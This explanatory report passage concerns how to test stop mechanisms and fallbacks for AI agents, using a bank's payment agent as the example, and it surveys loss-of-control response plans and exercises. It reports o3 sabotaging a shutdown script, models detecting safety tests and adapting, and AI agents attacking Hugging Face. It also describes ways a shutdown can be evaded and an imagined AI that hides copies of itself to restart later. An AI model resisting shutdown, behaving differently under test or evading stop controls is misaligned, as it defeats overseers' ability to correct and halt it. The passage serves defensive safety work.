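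The bank can still make a decision by working with ranges and break-even values. At three stops a year, its fallback breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a $40 million disaster by 0.5 percentage points. If experts believe the reduction is between 1 and 5 points, the fallback is worth keeping, and the bank needn't settle their disagreement. If their range is 0.1 to 2 points, better evidence could change the decision and may be worth paying for. For an $80 million disaster, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough to break even.

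## Testing whether a fallback works when called on

If the bank's fallback fails in one stop out of ten, the average cost of a stop nearly doubles, so the bank needs to know how likely such a failure is, which it can't learn from daily work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish a *fault*, such as a mistake in a program, from a *failure*, in which the system departs from what people expect of it. A fallback can contain a fault for years before it fails, because the fault affects nobody until the agent stops. The agent itself is in constant use, so a fault in it soon affects somebody's payment.

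Such faults build up through ordinary changes. The password that connects the old fraud rules to the customer database expires. A new version of the payment system adds a field that the rules can't read. Someone deletes an alarm because it has never gone off. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes how similar drift could occur in companies that use AI agents to write software. Staff grant more and more exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the work grows. Each change is reasonable on its own, but they weaken the controls at the same time. Upgrading the model can create a gap in monitoring overnight, because staff set up the monitors for the previous model.

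### The probability of failure on demand

The *probability of failure on demand*, or PFD, is the chance that a standby mechanism does not work when someone calls on it. For a part that staff test at regular intervals, engineers use the approximation

*PFD ≈ λτ/2*

Here *λ* is the number of hidden failures a year and *τ* is the time between tests in years. The chance that the part fails between two tests is about *λτ*. A failure can happen at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The part is therefore out of order about *λτ*/2 of the time.

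Suppose the bank's fallback develops a hidden failure once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. If the bank tests it once a year, the probability of failure on demand is 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2, or 10%. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.8%. Each failed fallback costs the bank $3.6 million more than a working one. With one stop every two years, monthly testing therefore cuts the average loss from failed fallbacks from $180,000 a year to $15,000. The 11 extra tests save $165,000 a year, so the bank can spend up to $15,000 on each before they cost more than they save.

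The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that staff repair it at once. Real tests find only some. If the monthly test catches 80% of faults, and only a full switchover every two years catches the rest, the probability is

*(0.8 × 0.2 × 1/12)/2 + (0.2 × 0.2 × 2)/2 ≈ 0.7% + 4% = 4.7%*

Most of the remaining risk comes from faults that the monthly test can't detect. Running that test weekly would hardly help, but a full switchover every six months would reduce the total risk to about 1.7%.

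### What clean tests prove

If a fallback fails with probability *p* each time, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, the bank finds the *p* that makes this probability 5%. It can then rule out higher failure rates, but not lower ones.

| Successful tests, with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible with the results |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
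| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A fallback that fails 14% of the time would still pass 20 tests in a row about 5% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1%, the bank would need 299 tests without a failure, which would take 25 years at one test a month. If one test failed, it would need 473 tests in all.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real emergencies. Three hundred tests run in one night with the same payments and staff provide much less evidence than 300 tests run under varied conditions. Earlier results become less informative when the system changes. If the provider updates the model every three months and the bank tests monthly, at most three results apply to the current version.

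Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers of critical computer-controlled systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion tests without a failure. Engineers therefore also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for today's AI. They recommend placing as little trust as possible in the AI parts and guarding them with simpler systems. This favours the bank's old fraud rules over an older AI model as the final fallback.

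The bank can get more evidence by testing steps separately. A program can revoke the refund permission on a copy of the system 300 times in an hour, while a full switchover might be possible only twice a year. But if a fallback has five steps and each fails independently 1% of the time, the fallback will fail in almost 5% of emergencies. Separate tests also can't show whether one step passes the right information to the next. Real stops, including false alarms, are useful evidence too because nobody set them up to succeed.

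### Lessons from emergency generators

American nuclear plants normally start each emergency diesel generator about once a month, and rehearse a loss of outside power when the reactor is down for refuelling. Regulatory guidance sets a target reliability of 95% or 97.5% per demand, depending on the plant. According to industry averages published by the regulator in 2007, a generator had about a 0.5% chance of failing to start. Its chance of failing under load was about 0.3% in the first hour and slightly below 0.1% in each later hour.

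For a 24-hour power cut, these figures give a failure probability of 2.5% to 3%, and more than two thirds of that risk comes after the first hour. A test that only starts the engine misses most of it. The bank would make the same mistake if it tested its switchover for only ten minutes, because the test would end before the queue had grown or the reviewers had tired.

Even a good test record is weak evidence that a fallback will survive a cause of failure that the tests leave out. At Fukushima in March 2011, the emergency generators started after the earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded most of them.

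### Hazard analysis before testing

The bank can begin with a hazard analysis to decide which failures to test for. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's software. The analysts list the losses the company can't accept and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who controls what, and what information each controller receives.

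For each command, the analysts ask what would happen if nobody gave it, if someone gave it unnecessarily, or if it came too early, too late or out of order. They also ask whether someone could end it too soon or keep it going too long. One dangerous case is a kill command that arrives after the agent has produced harmful output. This can happen even if the switch works, because an alert may get stuck in a queue or staff may have to wait for approval.

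The analysis forbids dependencies that prevent rollback or shutdown, and it sets two further constraints in case one arises anyway. The company must detect the dependency and restore its ability to stop the agent before the agent takes any more actions that affect safety. If losses have already occurred, the company must stop the agent by other means, such as shutting down the machines, isolating the network or revoking credentials, and then remove the dependency before using the system again. Testing the normal stop button covers only part of this, so the bank should also test whether staff can stop the agent with the button disabled.

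The paper also lists ways in which a correct stop command can fail. Each suggests a test for the bank.

| How the stop can fail | A test at the bank |
|---|---|
| The agent still holds a password or token issued before staff changed its permissions | Revoke the refund permission, then request a refund through a session that was already open |
| Programs that the agent started keep running | Have the agent schedule a task, stop the agent, and check whether the task still runs |
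| The shutdown depends on the agent's cooperation | Freeze the agent so that it can't respond, then try to stop it |
| The command reaches the wrong copy of the agent | Run several copies and check which one stops |
| The agent has moved to another server | Move it without updating the stop control, then give the command |
| The stop interrupts a half-finished operation | Stop the agent between withdrawing money from one account and crediting another |

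People must also be able to detect and stop a dangerous action before it takes effect. If the bank's monitor takes 10 minutes to raise an alert and the duty manager takes another 20 to act, the agent can issue 30 refunds in the meantime. Delaying refunds by an hour would give them enough time to intervene, but only if a test confirms that the 30 minutes are realistic.

The paper also examines AI companies' published safety frameworks and other public documents. It found a named authority that could expand a model's use before an audit was complete, but none that could restrict it. This is a gap in the public record, and companies may have filled it internally. The bank can check for the same gap by asking, at the start of each test, who has the authority to order the stop.

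The analysis uses no operational data. It describes a generic company reconstructed from public documents, and other analysts might well have produced a different list. A language model generated about 250 ways things could go wrong, and another instance of the model sorted them into broader types. By design, the paper doesn't rank them by likelihood, so the bank would have to use its own incident records to decide which tests to run first.

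### Five kinds of test

Tests range from reading documents to breaking something in the live service. More realistic tests can find more faults but usually cost more and carry more risk.

| Test | What the bank does | What it can reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Engineers check the plan, settings and permissions | An expired password or a retired model | Whether the parts work together |
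| Simulation | Staff stop a copy of the agent that handles invented payments | Steps in the wrong order, or programs that keep running | Differences between the copy and the live service |
| Shadow running | The substitute decides real payments, but its decisions have no effect | Poor accuracy or too little capacity | Faults in the switch itself |
| Planned switchover | The substitute takes over real payments at a chosen time | Faults in switching over and back | Problems that arise only when the agent is misbehaving |
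| Fault injection | Engineers deliberately cause a fault in the live service | Whether monitors and staff notice, and whether the switch still works | Faults that nobody thought to inject |

Shadow running is especially useful for AI, because the bank can compare two systems on the same payments without affecting customers. If the agent and the old rules disagree on 5% of payments, or 300 an hour, reviewers can check a random sample of the disagreements to see which system was right. But the bank has to make sure the rules don't use anything the agent produces. If they use a risk score from the agent, they will do well in shadow running but fail as soon as the agent stops.

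A planned switchover can start with 1% of payments, or 60 an hour, and grow if the results are good. The bank should eventually run the switchover on a busy day, because it learns little from a test on a quiet night about how the fallback would handle a Saturday in December.

Fault injection in live services is also called *chaos engineering*. Around 2010, Netflix built a tool called Chaos Monkey that shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers were available to respond. Netflix later rehearsed the loss of an entire Amazon cloud region. To run an experiment, engineers define normal service in measurable terms, predict that it will continue despite a particular fault, and inject that fault into a small part of the system. They end the experiment if the service moves outside agreed limits.

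An AI system can keep running but give wrong answers, and switching off servers doesn't test whether anyone would notice. To test for this silent degradation without harming customers, the bank could make the agent issue wrong refunds to the bank's own accounts and measure how long the monitors take to raise an alert.

### What to record

The bank should decide what counts as a pass before the test, so that nobody can excuse a poor result afterwards. Four measures cover the main stages. The results below are invented.

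| Measure | How to measure it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the order until the agent's last action takes effect | 9 minutes |
| Actions that continued | Refunds in the payment service's own log after the order | 9 |
| Quality of the substitute | Share of wrong decisions in a random sample of 300 | 4%, against the agent's 1% |
| Time to restore | From the decision to bring the agent back until the queue is normal | 40 minutes |

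The bank should measure the stop at the payment service, because in this test the agent's control screen might have shown "stopped" after two minutes while queued refunds kept going out for another seven. The quality figure is also imprecise. Twelve errors in 300 decisions are compatible with a true error rate between about 2% and 7%, so a small change between two tests may be chance.

### Tests on AI systems

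The best-known shutdown tests of 2025 examined how models behaved rather than how well services kept running. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The models could edit the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs despite being told to allow the shutdown.

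As a stop mechanism, the script had an estimated 7% probability of failure on demand (95% confidence interval about 3% to 14%). This estimate applies only to this model, this task and a switch that the model can edit. The natural next test is to repeat the runs with a switch that it can't edit.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 tested switchover more realistically than any planned test, because programmers moved to another model without time to prepare. They completed about as much work as before, but most could switch by choosing another model from a list, which is much easier than switching the model behind a bank's payment review.

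### Harm done by tests

The Chernobyl disaster began during a test of a fallback. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need up to about a minute before they could run the cooling pumps. Engineers wanted to find out whether the turbine could power the pumps until then as it slowed down. On April 25, 1986, a grid controller asked the plant to postpone the test, so a night shift that had not prepared for it ended up running it. The reactor's power dropped far below the planned level, but the operators went ahead, with several safety systems switched off.

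Early the next morning, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. Because of a design flaw in the control rods, inserting them at first increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. Power surged, and the reactor exploded within seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby classify Chernobyl as a *system failure*, which often comes from unexpected interactions among parts that each work as specified.

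The test plan had assumed a power level that the reactor no longer had. The bank should set similar conditions for its own tests and cancel a test if they are not met, even if rescheduling is inconvenient. For example, it might call off a switchover if fewer than 25 reviewers are on duty or the queue exceeds 500 payments. The staff running the test should also be able to end it without relying on the mechanism under test.

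Frequent testing can wear out a standby. In 1984 the American nuclear regulator moved to reduce the number of fast cold starts in generator tests, because they strained the engines so much. Testing may also take the fallback out of use. If each test does so for a time *t*, the total probability that the fallback is unavailable is about *λτ*/2 + *t*/*τ*, which is lowest when *τ* = √(2*t*/*λ*). With 0.2 hidden failures a year and four hours per test, the best interval is about 25 days. Daily tests would leave the bank without its fallback for a sixth of the time.

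A test of AI agents can also harm outsiders, as OpenAI's did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, so a tester may not notice trouble in time. Tests are safer with invented accounts and credentials that don't work anywhere else, because an agent that escapes can then do less damage.

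### When staff or models expect the test

Staff prepare for a test if they know when it will happen. The bank's reviewers might log on within two minutes of a planned switchover but need 25 minutes in a real emergency at 3 a.m. The bank can tell staff to expect a test in the next month without giving the date, while a few people who know the exact time watch for problems. It should compare the test results with those from real stops and, if staff are consistently faster in tests, use the slower times in its plans.

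AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, to which 100 experts contributed, warns that testing before release is becoming harder because models increasingly recognise when people are studying them, according to the Transformer piece *Yoshua Bengio*. OpenAI has found that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a news summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. A model that resists only real shutdowns could therefore pass all 299 tests.

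More realistic tests may help, but nobody can be sure that a capable model hasn't noticed a difference between the test and real use. The bank can rely less on the model's honesty by testing the stop against an agent that is trying to avoid it. In an isolated environment, engineers would instruct a copy of the agent to keep issuing refunds by any means available, and then revoke its permissions. The copy doesn't need to believe the situation is real. A model with hidden goals might still hold back when asked to attack, so human experts should also try to get around the stop.

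### Independent verification of shutoffs

A company that tests its own shutdown mechanism chooses the time, the fault and the standard for success, and it has a commercial interest in passing. In September 2026, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* directed a state agency to recommend, by November 16, whether the law should require a "kill switch" for frontier models. The agency was also to consider having an independent organisation verify on an ongoing basis that the switch works. The order did not itself require a switch, and it gave the agency until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving such organisations.

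Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the resulting recommendations call for "verified risk-containment protocols" that companies could use to shut down their models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the shutdown procedures would include halting training and disabling autonomous agents, in coordination with cloud companies. Outside experts would periodically test whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The proposal acknowledges that models already released onto independent servers would be hard to disable.

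Verifiers may be reluctant to fail a company that pays them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The recommendations therefore suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, and be able to revoke the licence of an auditor that isn't independent enough.

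A legal requirement would also have to specify how much evidence is enough. A verifier who watches one successful shutdown every three months has seen 12 successes after three years, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. More frequent tests of separate steps, together with an inspection of the design, would give better evidence.

A full shutdown test of a widely used model would cut off every deployer that depends on it. The verifier could instead stop the model in one region or on one group of servers. If the provider told its customers the period in which the stop might occur, the bank could use the same event to test its own fallback. The test would also show whether many customers can move to their substitutes at the same time.

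## Response plans and the exercises that test them

A stop mechanism can pass every technical test and still fail in an emergency because the staff on duty don't know who may use it. A response plan settles this beforehand. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a set of slides from a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, lists nine topics a plan should cover. They include who makes the decisions, how staff verify an incident, how they keep affected systems and data as evidence, and who revises the plan afterwards. Another is the choice between continuing to watch a suspect system ("surveillance") and stopping it ("interdiction").

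A plan for a fallback also needs an order of steps and a condition for ending. The bank's could fit on one page.

| Item | Entry in the bank's plan |
|---|---|
| Roles | The duty manager leads, an engineer operates the stop, a senior reviewer runs the queue, and one person records every decision |
| Trigger | A security alert that nobody has shown to be false within 30 minutes, or an error rate above that of the old fraud rules |
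| Authority | The duty manager may stop the whole agent without asking anyone; her deputy takes over if she doesn't answer within five minutes |
| Order of steps | Revoke the refund permission, extend the holds on suspicious payments, stop the program, clear its queue, start the old rules, call the reviewers |
| Contacts | The provider's emergency line, the card networks, the largest merchants and the regulator |
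| Communication | Ordinary telephones and a printed list of numbers |
| Ending | The repair passes two independent tests, the head of risk approves the restart, and the agent begins with 1% of payments |

The printed list matters because the bank may otherwise depend on the failed AI to organise its response. If staff look up telephone numbers with a search tool that runs on the same provider's model, a failure of that model would disable both the search tool and the agent. An AI assistant that summarises alerts for the duty manager is even riskier, because it could omit a crucial alert if it were compromised. Telephones can also fail or become overloaded, as Waymo's emergency line did, so the reviewers should have standing instructions to log on if they see that the agent is down and they can't reach anyone.

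Some of the contacts in a response plan have to be outside the organisation. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a named security contact at each company would have given investigators someone to take their evidence to, although it wouldn't have shown OpenAI that its own agents were responsible.

### Published plans for losing control of an AI system

The bank's plan covers one service. Researchers have also begun to write plans for governments and AI developers to use if nobody controls an AI system. The most detailed response plan is in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which covers incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is no use when control can't be regained, so he recommends preventing such situations, for instance by giving power stations physical shutoffs that no software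 can bypass.

Gruetzemacher divides the remaining incidents by cause. In an accidental loss of control, many agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, though no system is trying to escape. The danger ends when someone breaks the connection between them. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for these cases, like those on stock exchanges. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Officials respond with increasingly severe measures, each authorised at a higher level, and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

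Three classes of severity determine how far the response may go.

| Class | Response to an accidental loss of control | Response to an adversarial one |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restriction of infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolation, and checkpoints where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, and other AI systems deployed against it |
| 1: serious restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, and limits on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, and a coordinated international response |
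| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic harm |

An adversarial system could restart after it has been contained. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden copies of its weights on household devices, along with a small program that reads the news and restarts the system after reports that restrictions are easing. He wants officials to neutralise the threat before they relax any restriction, and wants machines to return in a diagnostic "safe mode". This is a stricter condition for ending a fallback than the bank's two tests.

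The main difficulty is that responders have to know the cause before they can choose a column. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell an accident from an attack, and he leaves detection and verification to later work. In one of his accidental scenarios, the combined behaviour of AI systems resembles an attack. A sensible default would be to trip the circuit breaker first, because it is quick and reversible, and then treat the incident as adversarial until the evidence shows otherwise. This would prolong some accidents unnecessarily.

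He suggests that a measure becomes justified when the damage to society exceeds roughly what the measure itself would cause, but the threshold for moving up a class should depend on the damage still to come. Suppose a Class 1 shutdown would cost $10 billion, and an incident has done $1 billion of damage so far, with the total doubling every day. Officials who wait until the damage reaches $10 billion will act a little over three days later, at a total cost of $20 billion. Acting at once would have cost $11 billion.

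The scheme is also unsettled on whether to use circuit breakers for Class 2, at the top of its scale. It lists them, but Gruetzemacher warns that automatic triggers generally don't suit that class, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

Two RAND papers from 2025 deal more with institutions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It calls for AI developers to write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and for governments to consider making companies report incidents. The second paper, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that response planning is urgent. Gruetzemacher describes it as offering an initial outline that focuses on institutional and governance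 prerequisites.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts incidents by severity and how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "Deviation" causes too little damage to meet the US Department of Homeland Security's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The playbook is mostly about prevention, and tells deployers to limit where a system works, what it can reach and what it may do. It also calls for emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect, but leaves their contents to others.

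These categories describe outcomes, which an official can't know in the first hour of an incident, so observable behaviour is a better trigger for a response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, deception and the manipulation of human operators, so that an organisation can agree on its response before a critical threshold is crossed.

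No published exercise appears to have tested any of these plans. China has formally gone further by naming AI security incidents in its national emergency plan of February 2025, alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Listing these incidents makes officials responsible for them but doesn't specify which system to stop.

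### Discussion-based, functional and full-scale exercises

American emergency planners classify exercises by how much of the response people carry out. In a *discussion-based* exercise, of which the *tabletop* is the best-known form, a facilitator describes an emergency and the participants say what they would do. The bank could gather ten people for two hours and ask who would call the provider if the duty manager were ill. This is cheap and can reveal gaps in authority, but it doesn't test whether a participant who says "I would revoke the refund permission" has the password to do so.

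In a *functional* exercise, people make decisions and coordinate in real time, while organisers simulate everything outside the room. At the bank, the duty manager would receive a real alert on her phone, make real calls and issue real orders, but the engineer would stop a copy of the agent. In a *full-scale* exercise, everyone carries out the plan with real equipment. The reviewers would log on at night and decide on live payments, and merchants would receive the actual notice. A drill practises a single step, such as a switchover.

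An organisation usually works up from one type of exercise to the next. If a tabletop exercise shows that nobody has the authority to stop the agent, the bank should fix that before it pays 30 reviewers to come in at 3 a.m.

### Exercises with AI scenarios

The US cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, at a Microsoft office in Virginia. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours practising how to share information and respond together to a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records a second exercise, which also included international partners. CISA used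 the exercises to develop a playbook on sharing information about AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025. Of the AI plans mentioned here, the playbook is the most closely tied to exercises, but it covers cooperation between organisations and not how to stop a model.

RAND has since run exercises on larger emergencies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour tabletop exercise run four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants (seven current or former senior officials, ten government staff and 33 analysts) played members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that the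 attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

The players' choices depended heavily on who they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for further aggression, perhaps around Taiwan, but if rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to contain it. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. The bank's plan can do the same, because revoking the refund permission is right whether the cause is a bug, an intruder or a misaligned model.

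Players in all four runs wanted to shut down particular groups of machines, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first or what the side effects would be. In one run, players pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, which would leave the government unable to coordinate its response. In two runs, players disagreed about whether to encourage the public to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines.

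This is useful evidence about what well-informed people felt they lacked. It provides little evidence of how the government would perform, because the participants had no preparation or existing plan to follow, and RAND had chosen the threat. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs. They suggest that future players might receive a ready-made playbook to criticise, which would bring the exercises closer to the published plans.

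*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had leverage over its developer, but that leverage no longer helped once a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model in the second turn.

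Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. The sessions support Somani and colleagues' complaint about missing thresholds, but RAND staff worked on both projects, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

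RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about AI and job losses before escalating to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to establish who was responsible in time to act. State and local officials, who might face such a campaign first, lacked clear communication with federal agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* uses a scenario closer to one that would call for a fallback, involving ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company.

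AI companies disclose little about their own exercises. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were working through scenarios in which a rogue AI system damages critical infrastructure. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss "a range of potential scenarios". Neither the scenarios nor the results are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exercises have changed anything.

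As far as the published accounts show, all these exercises were discussions. Nobody had to stop a model, even a simulated one, so the exercises provide no response times or failure rates.

### Nuclear plants and the power grid

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal rules began to require American nuclear plants to act out their emergency plans in regular exercises, not just discuss them. Plants normally hold these exercises every two years with state and local authorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluates the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates the state and local authorities. The scenarios must vary over an eight-year cycle. One must involve an armed attack and another a rapid escalation, and at least one must involve little or no release of radiation, so that staff don't learn to expect a large release every time.

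The rules set time limits that evaluators can measure staff against. Staff have 15 minutes to recognise and declare which of four emergency classes applies, and another 15 to notify the state and local governments. The commission also tracks how often each plant classifies emergencies, sends notifications and recommends protective measures correctly and on time. A plant that does so less than 90% of the time over two years faces closer oversight. If an exercise fails to show that the plan would protect the public, the commission can require another.

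AI developers could copy the deadlines and the outside evaluators quite soon. They couldn't yet copy the score for classification, because they have no agreed emergency classes. Gruetzemacher's three classes might be a starting point if someone could define their boundaries, which he describes as grey.

The power sector's GridEx exercise shows how to rehearse an emergency that affects many companies at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets the grid's reliability standards, has run it every two years since 2011, most recently in November 2025. Thousands of people from utilities and government agencies take part from their own workplaces, responding to a simulated cyber and physical attack, and executives hold a separate tabletop exercise. Each utility adapts the scenario to its own equipment, and nobody switches off real power lines.

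GridEx is voluntary and doesn't grade utilities pass or fail, so it reveals coordination problems without showing that any one company is ready. In an AI version, a provider could announce the simulated withdrawal of a model to all its customers on the same morning, to test whether their backup providers could take them all on at once.

### How to grade a plan

Organisers should set an exercise's pass marks beforehand, as they would for a technical test. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley reports advice from consultants and security companies to start with a specific weakness and measurable objectives. One of them warns that participants otherwise end up playing a game with no measurable outcome. The bank might require the duty manager to decide within 30 minutes of an alert, and 25 of the 30 reviewers to log on within 20 minutes of her call.

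Exercises shouldn't score teams on speed alone. If every scenario contains a real danger, a team that stops the agent at the first alert will always get full marks. The scenario bank should include some harmless events, such as a surge of refunds after a shop recalls a faulty product, and teams should get credit for recognising that they are harmless.

Adding surprises to an exercise tests whether the plan still works when other things go wrong. Hurley's sources suggest tool failures, time pressure and a chief information officer stuck in a lift. For the bank, good surprises would be a duty manager who doesn't answer, a busy emergency line at the provider, and a forged message from the regulator. The organisers should keep these secret until the exercise begins.

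Observers should come from outside the team that wrote the plan. They should note times and decisions as they happen, because participants tend to remember a smoother response than the one they gave. They also must not help. If an observer tells the engineer where to find the password, the bank will record a success that it couldn't repeat without the observer.

The bank can compare two plans by testing them on the same scenario. Suppose it randomly assigns eight similar teams, four to each plan, and measures how long each team takes to stabilise the queue. If the plans were equally good, the chance that all four teams with the new plan would beat all four with the old one is 1 in 70, so that result would be fairly strong evidence for the new plan. With two teams on each plan, the chance is 1 in 6, so the same result would be weak evidence. The bank shouldn't use the same teams for both plans,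 since they would do better the second time just from knowing the scenario.

The same problem affects retesting, because repeating a scenario would mostly test the staff's memory of it. If the reviewers logged on late because half the telephone numbers were out of date, the bank should correct the list and then run a different scenario that also depends on it.

### Whether exercises improve real responses

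Evidence that exercises improve performance in real emergencies is limited and comes mainly from health care. In 2004 Edbert Hsu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University systematically reviewed studies of how hospitals train staff for mass-casualty events. They found that drills familiarised staff with procedures and exposed problems in command, communication and patient flow, but the studies were too weak for firm conclusions about effectiveness. A 2017 review of health emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues similarly found that participants generally reported knowing more and feeling better prepared, but that evidence from later emergencies was scarce.

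Better evidence is hard to get because large emergencies are rare and no two are alike. Organisations that hold exercises often may also be better managed in other ways, so a good response doesn't prove that the exercises helped.

Researchers often measure participants' confidence instead, which is a poor substitute. In 2006, David Davis and colleagues reviewed studies that compared doctors' assessments of their own competence with outside measurements. They found a weak relationship, none, or an inverse one in 13 of 20 comparisons. Doctors' everyday competence differs from performance in an emergency, but people have no obvious reason to judge themselves more accurately in a situation they have never faced. Confidence still has some value, since a duty manager who doubts her authority may hesitate to stop the agent. The bank can check whether staff's confidence is justified by asking them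 before an exercise how long each step will take and comparing their answers with the observers' times.

AI services could provide better evidence than hospitals because they fail more often. When a large provider has an outage, hundreds of its customers face the same emergency at once. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of willing firms to hold an exercise this year and the other half to hold it next year, then compare how quickly each half switches to its fallbacks during outages between the two exercises. This would test the response to ordinary failures, but not to an AI system that resists.

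The problems an exercise finds may also go largely unfixed. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, and concluded that the country's preparations were insufficient for a severe one. The public inquiry into Covid-19 later heard that only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations had been completed when that pandemic began. The bank should therefore give each fault an owner and a deadline, and count an exercise as finished only when the repairs have passed a retest.

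### Secrecy and scrutiny

The British government didn't publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, months after a newspaper had printed a leaked copy. Earlier publication might have pressured ministers to carry out the recommendations. Secrecy can also be routine, with no intent to avoid embarrassment. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that CISA followed standard practice for tabletop exercises by not disclosing the incident its participants had simulated.

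Organizations have good reasons to keep some details of their plans private. A fraudster who knows that 120 refunds an hour will trigger an alert can stay below that rate. Someone with the bank's contact list can tie up its phone lines or impersonate the regulator. An AI system might also read a published plan. The program Gruetzemacher imagines, which waits for restrictions to ease, would work better if it had access to the conditions for easing them.

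Gruetzemacher also thinks that credible containment measures could deter an AI system from trying to take control by making its success less certain. This is speculative, since it assumes that the system would weigh its chances roughly as a hostile government would. If he is right, the measures can't be kept completely secret, because they would only deter a system that knows they exist.

The stronger objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't distinguish a secret plan from no plan. If a provider says only that it has rehearsed a shutdown, the bank can't judge whether older models would be available, how much notice customers would get or who would answer its calls.

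Most of what customers and regulators need to know would do little to help an attacker. A provider could publish who may order a stop, what kinds of evidence they consider, how quickly they aim to act, when it last held an exercise and which pass marks it missed. It could withhold telephone numbers, passwords, exact detection limits and future scenarios. Exercises at nuclear plants work in much this way. Staff don't see the scenario beforehand, but the evaluators' findings normally become public afterwards.

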